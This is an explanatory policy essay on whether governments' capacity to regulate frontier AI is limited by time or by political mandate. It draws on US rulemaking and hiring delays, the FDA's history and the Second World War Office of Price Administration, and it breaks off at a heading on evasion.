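# Is AI regulatory capacity limited by time or by political mandate?

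## What is regulatory capacity, and what could be limiting it?

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to learn what an industry is doing, test its products, and write and enforce rules for it. Since about 2023, several governments have been trying to build this capacity for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. People disagree about what limits them. Some argue that regulators need years to mature, and that slowing or pausing AI development would give them that time. Others argue that states build capacity quickly once regulators are granted powers and money, and that the political will to grant them is missing.

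Suppose one regulator has a full budget but only three months, while another has ten years but no budget. The first can sign a lease and advertise jobs, but three months is too short for its inspectors to begin inspections, which will worry anyone who thinks time is scarce. Those who think political will is scarce will worry more about the second, which still has no inspectors after a decade. Real agencies often lack both time and money, so a weak agency is poor evidence for either view until someone works out which shortage made it weak.

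### The parts of capacity

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines state capacity as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". Regulatory capacity is the part of state capacity that concerns oversight. It consists of trained staff, legal powers, access to information, working procedures and credibility.

Most of these parts were familiar to students of regulation long before frontier AI. Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, write that a regulator depends on the amount and stability of its funding, the number and technical skill of its staff, and its ability to obtain, process and pass on information. They look beyond statutory powers because regulators with similar powers have performed rather differently. They also distinguish analytical capacity (understanding and forecasting trends) from the capacities to organise a regulatory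 process, to monitor and enforce, and to coordinate scattered agencies. No single official is likely to excel at all of these, and an agency can be good at one and poor at the rest.

Credibility is the least tangible part of regulatory capacity. In a policy brief from the University of Melbourne's law school, MDRAN (2025) treats credibility and legitimacy as foundational for an effective regulator. Credibility matters in practice because a company that expects a regulator to misjudge its product, or to back down, has less reason to cooperate.

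Legal powers are part of a regulator's mandate as well as its capacity. A legislature can grant a power in one vote, but the regulator does not fully have it until its lawyers know how to use it and companies expect them to use it.

### The parts of a mandate

A mandate is legal authority, money and sustained political backing for a stated task, and any of the three can be missing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's legal authority and independence separately from its funding, staffing and expertise. This is sensible because governments often supply one without the other.

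An agency can respond to a statutory order without doing the task, as happened in California. In 2023 the legislature ordered the state's technology department to list all high-risk automated decision systems in use at state agencies. According to Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, the department polled the agencies in two emails and reported that there were none. Yet the state's unemployment insurance programme uses a commercial algorithm to score applicants for likely fraud. Siegel Singh blames a lack of technical staff, but a very narrow reading of "high-risk" might have produced the same answer, so the case does not prove that expertise was the obstacle.

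One federal attempt to oversee AI failed because it lost political backing. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their internal safety tests and the measures protecting their model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate the burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, although it is hard to think of an oversight task that would demand less of a regulator. The proposal's legal basis was also open to dispute, since it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence.

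The word "sustained" therefore matters in the definition. Lodge and Mennicken think capacity grows only in fairly stable political and legal climates, and is unlikely to grow where companies can undo any decision by appealing to politicians or litigating for years. In their view, political backing has to last, so time matters even if political mandate is the limit.

Pahlka uses "mandate" more narrowly, to mean only an order, and argues that "telling an agency to do something doesn't help them do it". Agencies must obey decades of accumulated orders at once, so a new one rarely becomes a priority. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't address what happens when orders come with money and backing.

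Three public bodies hold the mandates most often in dispute for frontier AI:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests frontier models.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the US Commerce Department's testing centre, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
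- The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

### Four tasks with different lead times

A task's lead time is the time between when a regulator receives a mandate and when it first performs the task competently. AI oversight has no single lead time because it includes at least four tasks that draw on different parts of regulatory capacity: ordering a stop, testing a model, carrying out routine inspections and licensing, and writing rules that work and survive court challenges.

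**Ordering a stop.** An order to stop needs a legal power, an official willing to use it and a company within reach. It may need little else. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Making a halt last across many companies and countries is much harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes what it would take. States would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. For a halt of more than a few months, they would probably have to restrict some research too. Rival states would then have to verify all of this in one another's territory. An official could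 sign the order in a day, but states would still have to set up the monitoring and verification.

**Testing a model** takes computing power, access to the model, and a small number of people who are very hard to hire. Winter and Bullock rank recruiting and retaining talent above every other factor, and note that private pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames the government's own pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits give up investments.

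Pahlka gives an example of the last of these steps, hiring a willing expert. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team ran a contest to find security flaws in its software, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. When Cable applied for a job there, a personnel officer who did not recognise the skills on the résumé rejected the application and suggested selling computers at Best Buy for a few years. Senior officials had to intervene repeatedly before the Pentagon hired Cable. Pahlka adds that many officials wrongly believe the law forbids data scientists to assess other data scientists. The hiring problem looks like one of mandate because a legislature could rewrite the rules quickly, but a new statute may not change that belief very fast.

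Routine inspection and licensing are difficult because of their volume. An agency must handle many cases, treat similar ones alike and keep doing so after its founding staff have left. The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, are a partial guide. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the mix of technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise that officials must apply to complex cases. It also notes that hands-on supervision in earlier financial technology sandboxes proved extremely resource-intensive. Companies enter sandboxes by choice, so inspecting unwilling companies is presumably harder.

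**Durable rule-making.** Pahlka cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that a federal rule takes four years on average to pass through "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft and considers the public's objections. The law requires part of that delay. Lawmakers can waive the requirement, but Winter and Bullock point out that the public then loses a way to influence the rule.

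Passing a rule quickly also doesn't make it a good rule. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, and Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's definition would have been more or less obsolete. The comparison slightly overstates their point, since the $6 million excludes the experiments before the final run. Even so, correcting a cost threshold fixed in statute would have required a new bill. They would rather let an agency update such definitions, which is faster but requires an agency that understands the technology well enough to choose the next one.

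Capacity also varies by task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares governance efforts across six dimensions and finds evaluation, verification and accountability relatively weak, with incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border warnings further behind. This snapshot doesn't show whether a function lags because it takes a long time to build or because nobody has paid for it.

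### Two counterfactual questions

Two questions help to show whether time or political mandate is the limit. If the regulator received a full mandate today, how long would it take to do the task competently? And if years passed without a mandate, would its capacity grow?

Capacity is time-limited if it would still take years to build after a full mandate arrived. It is mandate-limited if it would come quickly with a mandate and would never come without one. Putting the two questions together gives four possible answers for any task:

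| | Capacity grows without a mandate | Capacity does not grow without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent soon after a mandate** | Neither limit matters for long | Mandate-limited: waiting achieves nothing |
| **Competent only years after a mandate** | Time-limited: waiting helps by itself | Both limits hold: the work takes years, and those years begin only with the mandate |

Time and political mandate can both limit regulatory capacity, as Winter and Bullock show, although the two sides of the dispute often talk as though only one could. Winter and Bullock write that "institutional lead times are long", because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful, flexible powers takes years. They conclude that governments should start spending now, and they oppose a moratorium. However, they assume the estimate of "years", so it needs support from cases in which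 a regulator received a mandate and the time it then took to build capacity can be measured.

Some regulatory capacity grows outside government while a state waits, even though an agency without money cannot hire. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models. A state that did nothing for five years could later hire their staff or buy their services, and their methods would have improved in the meantime at no cost to the state.

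Even years and money together do not guarantee competence. When Pahlka went to help California's unemployment agency in 2020, the agency had been working on buying one new computer system for eleven years, and none of its 5,000 staff understood how the existing systems worked together.

Waiting could even destroy a government's capacity to enforce a halt to frontier AI development. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours such a halt, argues that this capacity shrinks as AI chips spread and training becomes more efficient. Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose that training a model with some fixed, dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips today, and that the length of the training run stays the same. At the low estimate, it would take about 41 chips after five years (10,000 ÷ 3⁵). At the high estimate,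 it would take about three after only two years (10,000 ÷ 60²). Inspectors can find a building with 10,000 chips much more easily than three chips that fit under a desk. The range is too wide for planning, and the gains may not continue at either rate, but at any rate in that range, delay makes a halt harder to enforce.

### Why the answer matters for a pause

A pause is a halt, by law or agreement, to the development of more capable frontier AI, for a set time or until conditions are met. Since a 2023 open letter called for one, part of its appeal has been the time it might give governments. *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on that year's debate, describes a "regulatory pause" that would last until society had completed its social and political preparations. The idea has since reached AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to design their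 own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A month later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that society "may need the option to buy time", among other things to "strengthen oversight". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown now. If regulatory capacity is time-limited, a pause would give regulators months or years they could not get otherwise, but if it is mandate-limited, a pause without new powers and budgets would leave it unchanged. A pause would also require institutional capacity of its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists rule-making, monitoring, verification and enforcement among the duties institutions would have to perform during even a short pause, and asks which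 of them existing bodies could take on. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether the world still has the political capacity to stop at all.

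## Why might a regulator need years to mature?

The estimate that regulatory capacity takes years to build is one of four assumptions behind Winter and Bullock's essay. The others are that AI could cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee them because they will have military uses. Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to start building capacity before there is clear evidence of danger, because the regulator may otherwise have barely begun hiring when that evidence arrives.

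Winter and Bullock also expect governments to notice the evidence late. They point out that for over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. If a government is slow to see the need for a regulator and then slow to build one, the second delay adds to the first.

Winter and Bullock also think an agency learns by handling real information. Officials who start collecting reports from AI companies today will know how to store, read and share them when a dangerous model appears, and will make better decisions from them than officials who start during the emergency. They would spend almost any amount of public money on such preparation, but they see no need for a pause because the agency can grow while AI development continues. An advocate of a pause could accept all of this and still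 reply that the agency won't grow fast enough, so the disagreement depends on how long each part of the agency takes to build.

### Hiring and clearance

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien et al., 2025) has the most detailed American figures on hiring. LawAI, the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, published it. O'Brien and colleagues studied surge capacity, the outside experts a government can bring in within days or weeks in a crisis, and concluded that existing hiring law does not adequately provide for it.

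Even the government's faster hiring routes, which skip the usual public competition, routinely take three to six months, and each has its own restrictions. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and non-profits can lend staff to an agency, but companies, which employ much of the relevant expertise, cannot. An agency can appoint a company's researcher as a consultant, but consultants may not do the work of regular staff, and government pay for the role is capped at about $163,000 a year.

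Some recruits also need a security clearance. A Secret clearance takes several months. The highest level, Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence, takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. An expert who already holds a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. Foreign nationals cannot get a clearance, and many of the country's leading AI experts are immigrants.

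If an agency finishes hiring an expert before it starts the security clearance, the expert can read the most sensitive intelligence nine to eighteen months after hiring began, or later if the clearance takes more than a year. That is far too slow for a crisis, but it is less than "years", and staff who test models without classified material can start much sooner.

LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI experts, so an agency may need to hire a few experts before it can choose the rest well. Hiring in rounds like this could lengthen the delay. Using contractors only partly avoids the problem, because choosing a vendor under federal procurement rules can take up to two years. The agency also still needs its own experts, because contractors may advise on government decisions but may not make them.

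### Writing rules

The four-year average that Pahlka quotes for federal rules seems to come from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO timed 16 rules from the agency's first work on each to the publication of the final text, so the figure covers more than notice and comment. For most of the rules, the work before the public saw a draft took at least as long as the work afterwards.

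Average times also differed widely between agencies. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, took just over one year. Department of Transportation rules took just over three years, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules five and a half, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules seven. Only the securities rules were exempt from review by the White House budget office, which may partly explain their speed. These averages are rough because each covers only four rules, and GAO warned that its sample was not representative.

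Other counts give shorter times. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first listing on the government's agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 13 months, though its count includes rules that agencies issued instantly. Cato argues that certain agencies are habitually slow to make rules, not the whole federal government. The median rule takes just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

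An AI regulator would probably resemble the slow agencies, because the science is in dispute and the companies can afford to sue. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, works under similar conditions. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of seven years and nine months. Officials and outside experts blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts.

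Congress or a court had set a time frame for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the other 49. This comparison is the closest the figures come to a test of political will, and both sides can cite it. The standards with time frames took about 45% less time, but they still averaged more than four and a half years. Congress may have picked hazards that were easier to regulate, and it excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines alone probably don't explain the whole 45-month difference. But a deadline is only part of a mandate, and OSHA might have gone faster still with more staff.

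*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how some agencies respond to the delay by giving up on rules and turning to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but make the agencies harder for the public to hold to account. Dickinson thinks this is a reason not to write special rules for AI. General law on fraud, contracts and harm already exists, and judges can extend it one case at a time. This approach needs no new agency, but it isn't fast, because judges can rule only on the disputes that people bring to them.

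### Learning from cases

Agencies also learn from routine work, though how long this takes is harder to estimate. The Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects every American mine at least twice a year, and its officials told GAO that the inspectors' knowledge helps them write new standards. OSHA covers nearly every industry and has no such routine, so its staff must arrange time-consuming site visits to learn about a hazard. Even if Congress ordered twice-yearly inspections of AI companies tomorrow, the inspectors would need several rounds before they could tell an unusual finding from a normal one.

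Precedent builds up similarly. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk. OSHA issued a replacement in 1987, having learned from the loss what evidence the courts would demand. A clearer statute might have made that requirement plain from the start, but legislators can't foresee every such question, and they will probably foresee fewer than usual for a technology as new as frontier AI.

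Companies have to learn as well. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology firm, ran a drug trial without asking the FDA whether it would accept the trial's measure of success, and the FDA rejected the product. A former FDA official, writing in Asterisk, says such surprises are less likely now because the agency meets companies in advance and publishes detailed accounts of the evidence it expects. A new regulator has no comparable record to publish. It can borrow other agencies' procedures, but it has to find out for itself what counts as good evidence that an AI model is safe.

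Learning to test AI models depends more on the number of cases than on years. AI companies release new models every few months, so a testing body can get a lot of practice in two years if the companies give it access. Frequent releases don't build up court precedent as quickly. A pause in frontier development would cut off the supply of new models to practise on, although testers could go on studying the old ones.

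### Earning a reputation

The FDA is the best historical example of a regulator that needed years to mature. Carpenter (2010) argues in *Reputation and power* that the agency drew its power over the drug industry mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. The FDA dates from 1906 and spent its first three decades policing labels and contaminated products. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress gave it the authority to approve drugs before sale. In 1962 Congress added the authority to judge whether drugs work and to regulate clinical research. Carpenter's chapter titles describe 1944 to 1961 as an "ambiguous emergence" and 1961 to 1966 as the period when the agency's reputation "crystallized". On that dating, the FDA gained the reputation that made its power formidable about 25 years after it gained the power to approve drugs.

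The FDA earned much of this reputation in public. In 1937, its staff worked hard to recover the poisonous medicine from shops and homes. Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, declined to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Later, the agency defined the phases of a clinical trial and the meaning of "safety" and "efficacy", which its statutes had largely left open. Companies came to plan their research around these definitions, and judges tended to defer to the agency's decisions, a standing that no legislature could have granted by a vote.

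The quarter-century is not a minimum, because part of the delay came from a missing mandate. Until 1962 the FDA had no authority to judge whether a drug worked. The agency had helped to draft the 1962 reforms, which were failing in Congress until a Senate subcommittee leaked the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*. They passed within three months. An agency that has already shown competence can therefore help to win its own mandate, so a strict choice between time and political will is a bit too simple.

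The FDA's age did not protect its reputation either. The share of Americans who rated its work on drug safety and effectiveness as good or excellent fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after it was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. Yet the former official who reports these figures in Asterisk thinks the modern FDA is far better than the FDA of the 1970s, when its reputation was at its height. If that is right, reputation is a poor guide to competence, and a new regulator could be good at its job for years before people recognize it.

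The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulators go through a life cycle that ends in decline. Public anger leads to a new commission, which begins with energy and little experience. It then settles into routine and precedent, loses its political support, and ends up protecting the industry it was supposed to control. If Bernstein was right, more time would improve a regulator's procedures but make it less willing to use them. The evidence for a fixed cycle is weak, though. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with the predictions of different theories and found a pattern that ruled out the life cycle, although the results were tentative. Agencies do decline, as the FDA's recent history shows, but they don't seem to follow a timetable.

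### The pace of whole states

The most pessimistic estimates come from research on poor countries. In *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016) sorted 102 historically developing countries by how capable their governments were and how fast that was changing, and found that most were stuck. According to GovInsider's *Avoiding Asia's State Capacity Trap*, only eight of these countries had reached high capability, meaning roughly Uruguay's level. An earlier article by the same researchers, *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013), estimates that countries such as Haiti or Liberia will need many decades to reach India's level of capability and millennia to reach Singapore's.

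These figures are very weak evidence of how long one agency takes to build. They describe whole governments, including police forces and schools, while a single agency can recruit the best few hundred people in a country. The estimate of millennia also comes from dividing a large gap by a very small yearly gain. A country three points behind would need 3,000 years to catch up if it gained 0.001 points a year, but 300 if it gained 0.01, and neither number is a forecast. The governments that now want to oversee frontier AI also already have courts, universities and civil services that Liberia lacks.

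The researchers' explanation for the stagnation applies more widely. In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call it "premature load bearing": people expect a weak system to do more than it can, and the strain makes it weaker. ESID, a research centre on the politics of development, describes this as governments attempting "too much, too soon, with too little". A government copies the laws of a more capable country and hands them to officials who can't carry them out. The officials may learn to do their jobs only for show, and companies learn that nobody enforces the rules. *Capability Traps* also describes how an organisation can hide its failure by adopting the outward form of a successful one.

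Something similar could happen to an AI regulator in a rich country. If a legislature ordered a new agency with 30 staff and no agreed tests to license every frontier model within its first year, the agency would have to hold up the whole industry or approve applications it did not understand. Companies would soon notice, and the agency could end up with less credibility than if it had started with a smaller task. Even a generous mandate might therefore work better in stages. Winter and Bullock's plan avoids this problem by having governments build first and regulate later. A pause might not avoid it, because somebody would have to enforce it from the first day.

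### Which delays could a legislature remove?

People who blame a lack of political will can fairly reply that the law itself creates many of the delays in hiring and rule-making, and that legislators can change the law. Congress could raise the pay caps, let companies lend staff to agencies, pay for more clearance investigators, and have agencies accept one another's clearance decisions. Experts told LawAI that interim clearances, which let people start work before the final decision, can save several months. O'Brien and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, so that the wait for clearance happens before a crisis. The idea also appears in a 2026 US government plan.

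An example in Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay with Winter, supports this reply. Bullock says the early successes of UK AISI, which has a far larger budget than its American counterpart, show the importance of cultivating talent in government. If money made that much difference within a few years, at least some of the shortage elsewhere comes from a lack of mandate.

Rule-making procedure is also a legal choice. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and identified 128 that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal, many of them during the pandemic. Agencies usually declared that they had "good cause" to skip this step, but sometimes Congress had told them to. For nearly all the interim rules, agencies asked for comments after publication instead.

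Skipping steps has drawbacks. Background checks protect secrets, and conflict-of-interest rules stop people from regulating companies whose shares they own. Rules adopted quickly can also stay in place too long. When Congress created OSHA's powers in 1970, it let the agency adopt existing industry and federal standards within two years, without public comment. This gave OSHA a large body of rules almost at once, but GAO found that the vast majority of the industry standards among them had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. An AI rule that stayed the same for even five years could easily become useless.

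Congress is also slow to remove obstacles. Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But this is a delay in getting the mandate, so it doesn't count towards the lead time or support the view that regulators mature slowly.

The table sorts the main delays by what legislation could change.

| Source of delay | What a legislature could do | What would still take time |
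|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Raise pay, admit company staff, fund specialist recruiters | Finding and persuading scarce experts |
| Security clearance | Fund investigators, widen interim clearances, clear a reserve in advance | The background checks |
| Rule-making | Set deadlines, waive procedural steps | Deciding what to require and gathering evidence that will stand up in court |
| Casework | Pay for more frequent inspections and tests | Several rounds of real cases |
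| Precedent | Write clear powers and speed up appeals | Actual disputes and judgments |
| Reputation | Protect the agency's budget and staff | A visible record of sound decisions |

Adding these delays together would exaggerate the total, because many of them overlap. An agency can draft a rule while its staff wait for clearances. But it cannot learn from inspections until it has inspectors, or earn a reputation until it has made decisions. For a body that only tests models, the longest unavoidable sequence may be hiring a small team, getting access to models and running a few rounds of tests, which could plausibly take a year or two. A licensing agency also needs rules, a history of consistent decisions and some victories in court, so licensing is the part of AI oversight most likely to be limited by time.

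## How fast did governments build controls in the Second World War?

Peacetime agencies hire slowly and can take years over a single rule. The Second World War shows that strong political backing can remove much of that delay. Less than five months after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government capped the price of most of what Americans bought. However, officials had prepared for this before the attack, and the cap worked badly at first.

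### Producing weapons and controlling prices

The most famous wartime figures, those for production, are a poor guide to how quickly a state can learn to regulate. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that, with 1939 output set at 100, American aircraft production reached 1,842 in 1943, shipbuilding 1,815, and explosives and ammunition 3,803. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff traces the surge to a building boom in 1941 and 1942. He explains in *Price and Production Controls in World War II* (1996) that money and patriotism drew workers and materials to the war plants while the officials in charge of controls were still working out their policies. Even the "production miracle" is in dispute, because the economist Alexander Field found that productivity fell during the war (Rockoff, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*).

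AI oversight is much more like enforcing a price ceiling than awarding a government contract. A factory owner with a well-paid contract has every reason to fulfil it, but a shopkeeper earns less by obeying a price ceiling, so the government has to find violators and act against them.

### From an advisory commission to a price freeze

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) controlled American prices and rents and rationed scarce goods. It grew out of a First World War advisory commission, which President Roosevelt revived on 29 May 1940 with a division for price stabilisation. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Price Administration*, two reorganisations followed in the next 15 months, and the second created the OPA on 28 August 1941.

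At that point the agency had staff and a presidential order, but no statute. Roosevelt had asked Congress for one in July 1941, and the Emergency Price Control Act became law on 30 January 1942. *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), the Office of Price Administration's staff handbook, says that by early February officials had 105 price schedules, about 120 voluntary agreements with industry groups, and a large stock of records. This "jawbone control", as people called it, had little effect on the cost of living, but it gave the staff practice, so some of the agency's capacity grew before it had its full mandate.

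The Office of Price Administration (OPA) issued the General Maximum Price Regulation on 28 April 1942, 88 days after the Act. It froze prices at the highest level charged in March and covered almost everything ordinary consumers bought except many foods. Together with the earlier ceilings, it brought 66% of the cost of living under control. The figures below come from the handbook, the Bureau of the Budget's official wartime history (its chapter on prices is *Fighting Inflation*), and the OPA's *The Essential Role of Subsidies in the Stabilization Program* (1944).

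| Period | Share of living costs under OPA ceilings | Rise in the cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | No more than 4% | Just under 1% a month |
| May 1942 to April 1943 | 66% at first, over 90% by March 1943 | About 7% in total, or 0.6% a month |
| April 1943 to April 1944 | Over 90% | No significant change |

The OPA had an interest in looking effective, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a separate agency, compiled the cost-of-living index. The freeze slowed inflation in its first year but did not stop it until the second, when the government was also paying subsidies to hold down food prices.

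Rationing started even sooner. Japan's advance in the Pacific cut off 97% of the United States' crude rubber, and the OPA began rationing tyres on 27 January 1942, 51 days after Pearl Harbor. It set up about 8,000 local boards to do this, with help from administrators appointed by state governors. By the end of March 1943 it had started 13 rationing programmes, covering goods from petrol to shoes. The OPA told new employees in the handbook that there were no books on how to ration and that they would have to learn by experience. In January 1943 it also adopted an English system in which shopkeepers deposited ration coupons at a bank, which spared the local boards from counting them.

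In early 1943 the OPA had 48,500 paid employees and 50,000 volunteers, according to TIME magazine. The paid staff later passed 60,000, according to the La Crosse Public Library, and by then there were about 5,500 local boards.

Rent control had a similar history. By January 1942, volunteers in 34 states had formed 210 Fair Rent Committees, which could investigate complaints and shame landlords but could not compel anyone. The Act then let the OPA set maximum rents after giving each area 60 days to act on its own. The first federal limits took effect on 1 June 1942. In 34 large cities, rents fell back to their December 1941 level and stayed there for the rest of the year. By the end of March 1943, landlords had filed about 11 million registrations.

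### Two reasons for the early failures

*Fighting Inflation*, by the Bureau of the Budget's historians, describes the rules in the first months of the freeze as "more sweeping than the agency could administer effectively". The head office had enough staff by the summer of 1942, but few experienced managers. Lawyers and price officials often spent months agreeing on a policy, and the lawyers' fear of lawsuits made the regulations hard for the public to understand. Hundreds of businesses petitioned for relief, but the agency had no written guidance on which petitions to grant. The backlog of petitions delayed better rules by months. Many of the 25 district offices had opened in name only.

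The freeze also held some sellers' prices below their costs. One retailer could charge no more than $1.75 for a case of asparagus when the wholesale price had reached $2. Canners and distributors threatened to stop supplying food until the OPA raised their prices, and the agency eventually made the adjustments needed to move the 1942 crop.

A larger budget would not have fixed most of this quickly, because in the summer of 1942 the OPA had no managers who had run something similar and no past decisions to use as precedents.

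Food prices were different because the OPA lacked authority over them. The Act barred it from capping a farm product's price until that price reached the highest of four levels. One was 110% of "parity", the price that would restore farmers' purchasing power to what it had been just before the First World War. The Senate also voted 48 to 37 to require the Secretary of Agriculture's approval for any ceiling on farm goods. From May to September 1942, the prices of exempt goods rose by an average of 3.5% a month.

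In September Roosevelt threatened to act alone if Congress did not change the law by 1 October. Congress loosened the limits on 2 October, and three days later the OPA issued a regulation that brought another 14% of the cost of living under control. This task was clearly limited by mandate rather than time, because the staff and the method already existed and prices had only risen during eight more months of waiting.

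In a Gallup poll that August, 71% of Americans approved of freezing wages, salaries and food costs, and farmers and city-dwellers hardly differed. But the national farm organisations opposed tighter limits, and Congress listened to them. It granted the mandate in stages, even in wartime and with a large majority of the public in favour.

### Finding rules that people could enforce

Officials did not always use the experience of the First World War. Bernard Baruch, who had directed American war industry in that war, wanted a ceiling on all prices, wages and rents from the start, but in 1941 the government controlled only selected goods. This failed because, as Rockoff explains in an Econlib article, demand moved from the capped goods to the uncapped ones and drove their prices up faster. Officials could perhaps have saved a year by following Baruch, though according to *Fighting Inflation*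 the public would probably not have accepted a general ceiling before Pearl Harbor.

The general freeze was hard to check because an inspector or a customer could not easily tell what a particular shop had charged in March 1942. The OPA therefore began to replace it with ceilings in dollars and cents. For example, a wholesaler could charge no more than $27 for a hundredweight of the best frankfurters, whatever it had charged before. The number of regulations for particular industries rose from about 140 in May 1942 to over 330 by mid-March 1943.

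At first the agency's economists also wanted to adjust prices often, to relieve shortages in particular markets. Businesses lobbied for exceptions and the public complained of unfairness. In April 1943 Roosevelt issued a "hold-the-line" order that froze most prices. Rockoff thinks the order was easy to justify to the public, whatever its economic defects. By June the OPA had set simple ceilings on food prices in more than 130 metropolitan areas and added price panels to the local boards, according to its *O.P.A. Bulletin for Schools and Colleges, June 1943* (1943). Volunteers could now check a grocer's prices against a printed list. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who ran the OPA's price department, later described the whole system as something that had evolved, in a passage quoted in Phenomenal World (2022).

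Congress had also made the rules hard to overturn. A business had only a short time to object to a ceiling, and it had to protest to the OPA before appealing to a special court of three federal judges. The ceiling stayed in force in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which arose from the conviction of two Massachusetts butchers and their employer (EBSCO). The wartime law shows that a legislature can remove much of the delay that the threat of lawsuits adds to rule-making, if it is willing to restrict people's right to sue. The OPA still struggled to answer the protests on time.

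The lead time depends on the starting date. The OPA issued its first general rule three months after the Act, and had a system that held prices steady a little over 14 months after the Act. Counting from the advisory commission of May 1940, that system took almost three years.

### Borrowed staff

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) could not hire experienced price controllers, because the country had almost none. It recruited economists, lawyers, accountants and business people and taught them on the job. The OPA's *A Manual of Price Control* (1943) collects lectures from a training programme that Galbraith set up, partly to replace the many employees who had left for the armed forces. The lectures began in December 1942, seven months after the freeze took effect, which suggests that there was little time for training earlier.

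In the opening lecture, the OPA's first administrator, Leon Henderson, described the ideal team for one industry as an economist, a respected person from the industry, a young lawyer, a good accountant and a commodity specialist from a bank or Wall Street firm. He also liked recruits with some experience of the New Deal agencies of the 1930s, so the OPA, though new, inherited part of its expertise.

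Companies supplied labour too. In *A Theory of Price Control*, Galbraith argued that the prices of large industrial firms were relatively easy to control because the firms' own administrators could do much of the work and were willing to shift their allegiance to the government during the war. *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls* (Rockoff, 2009) tested this claim against a sample of court cases and the recollections of former officials. The large companies had a good record of compliance, but it depended on other wartime constraints, including those on the allocation of materials, so goodwill alone might not have been enough.

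### Evasion

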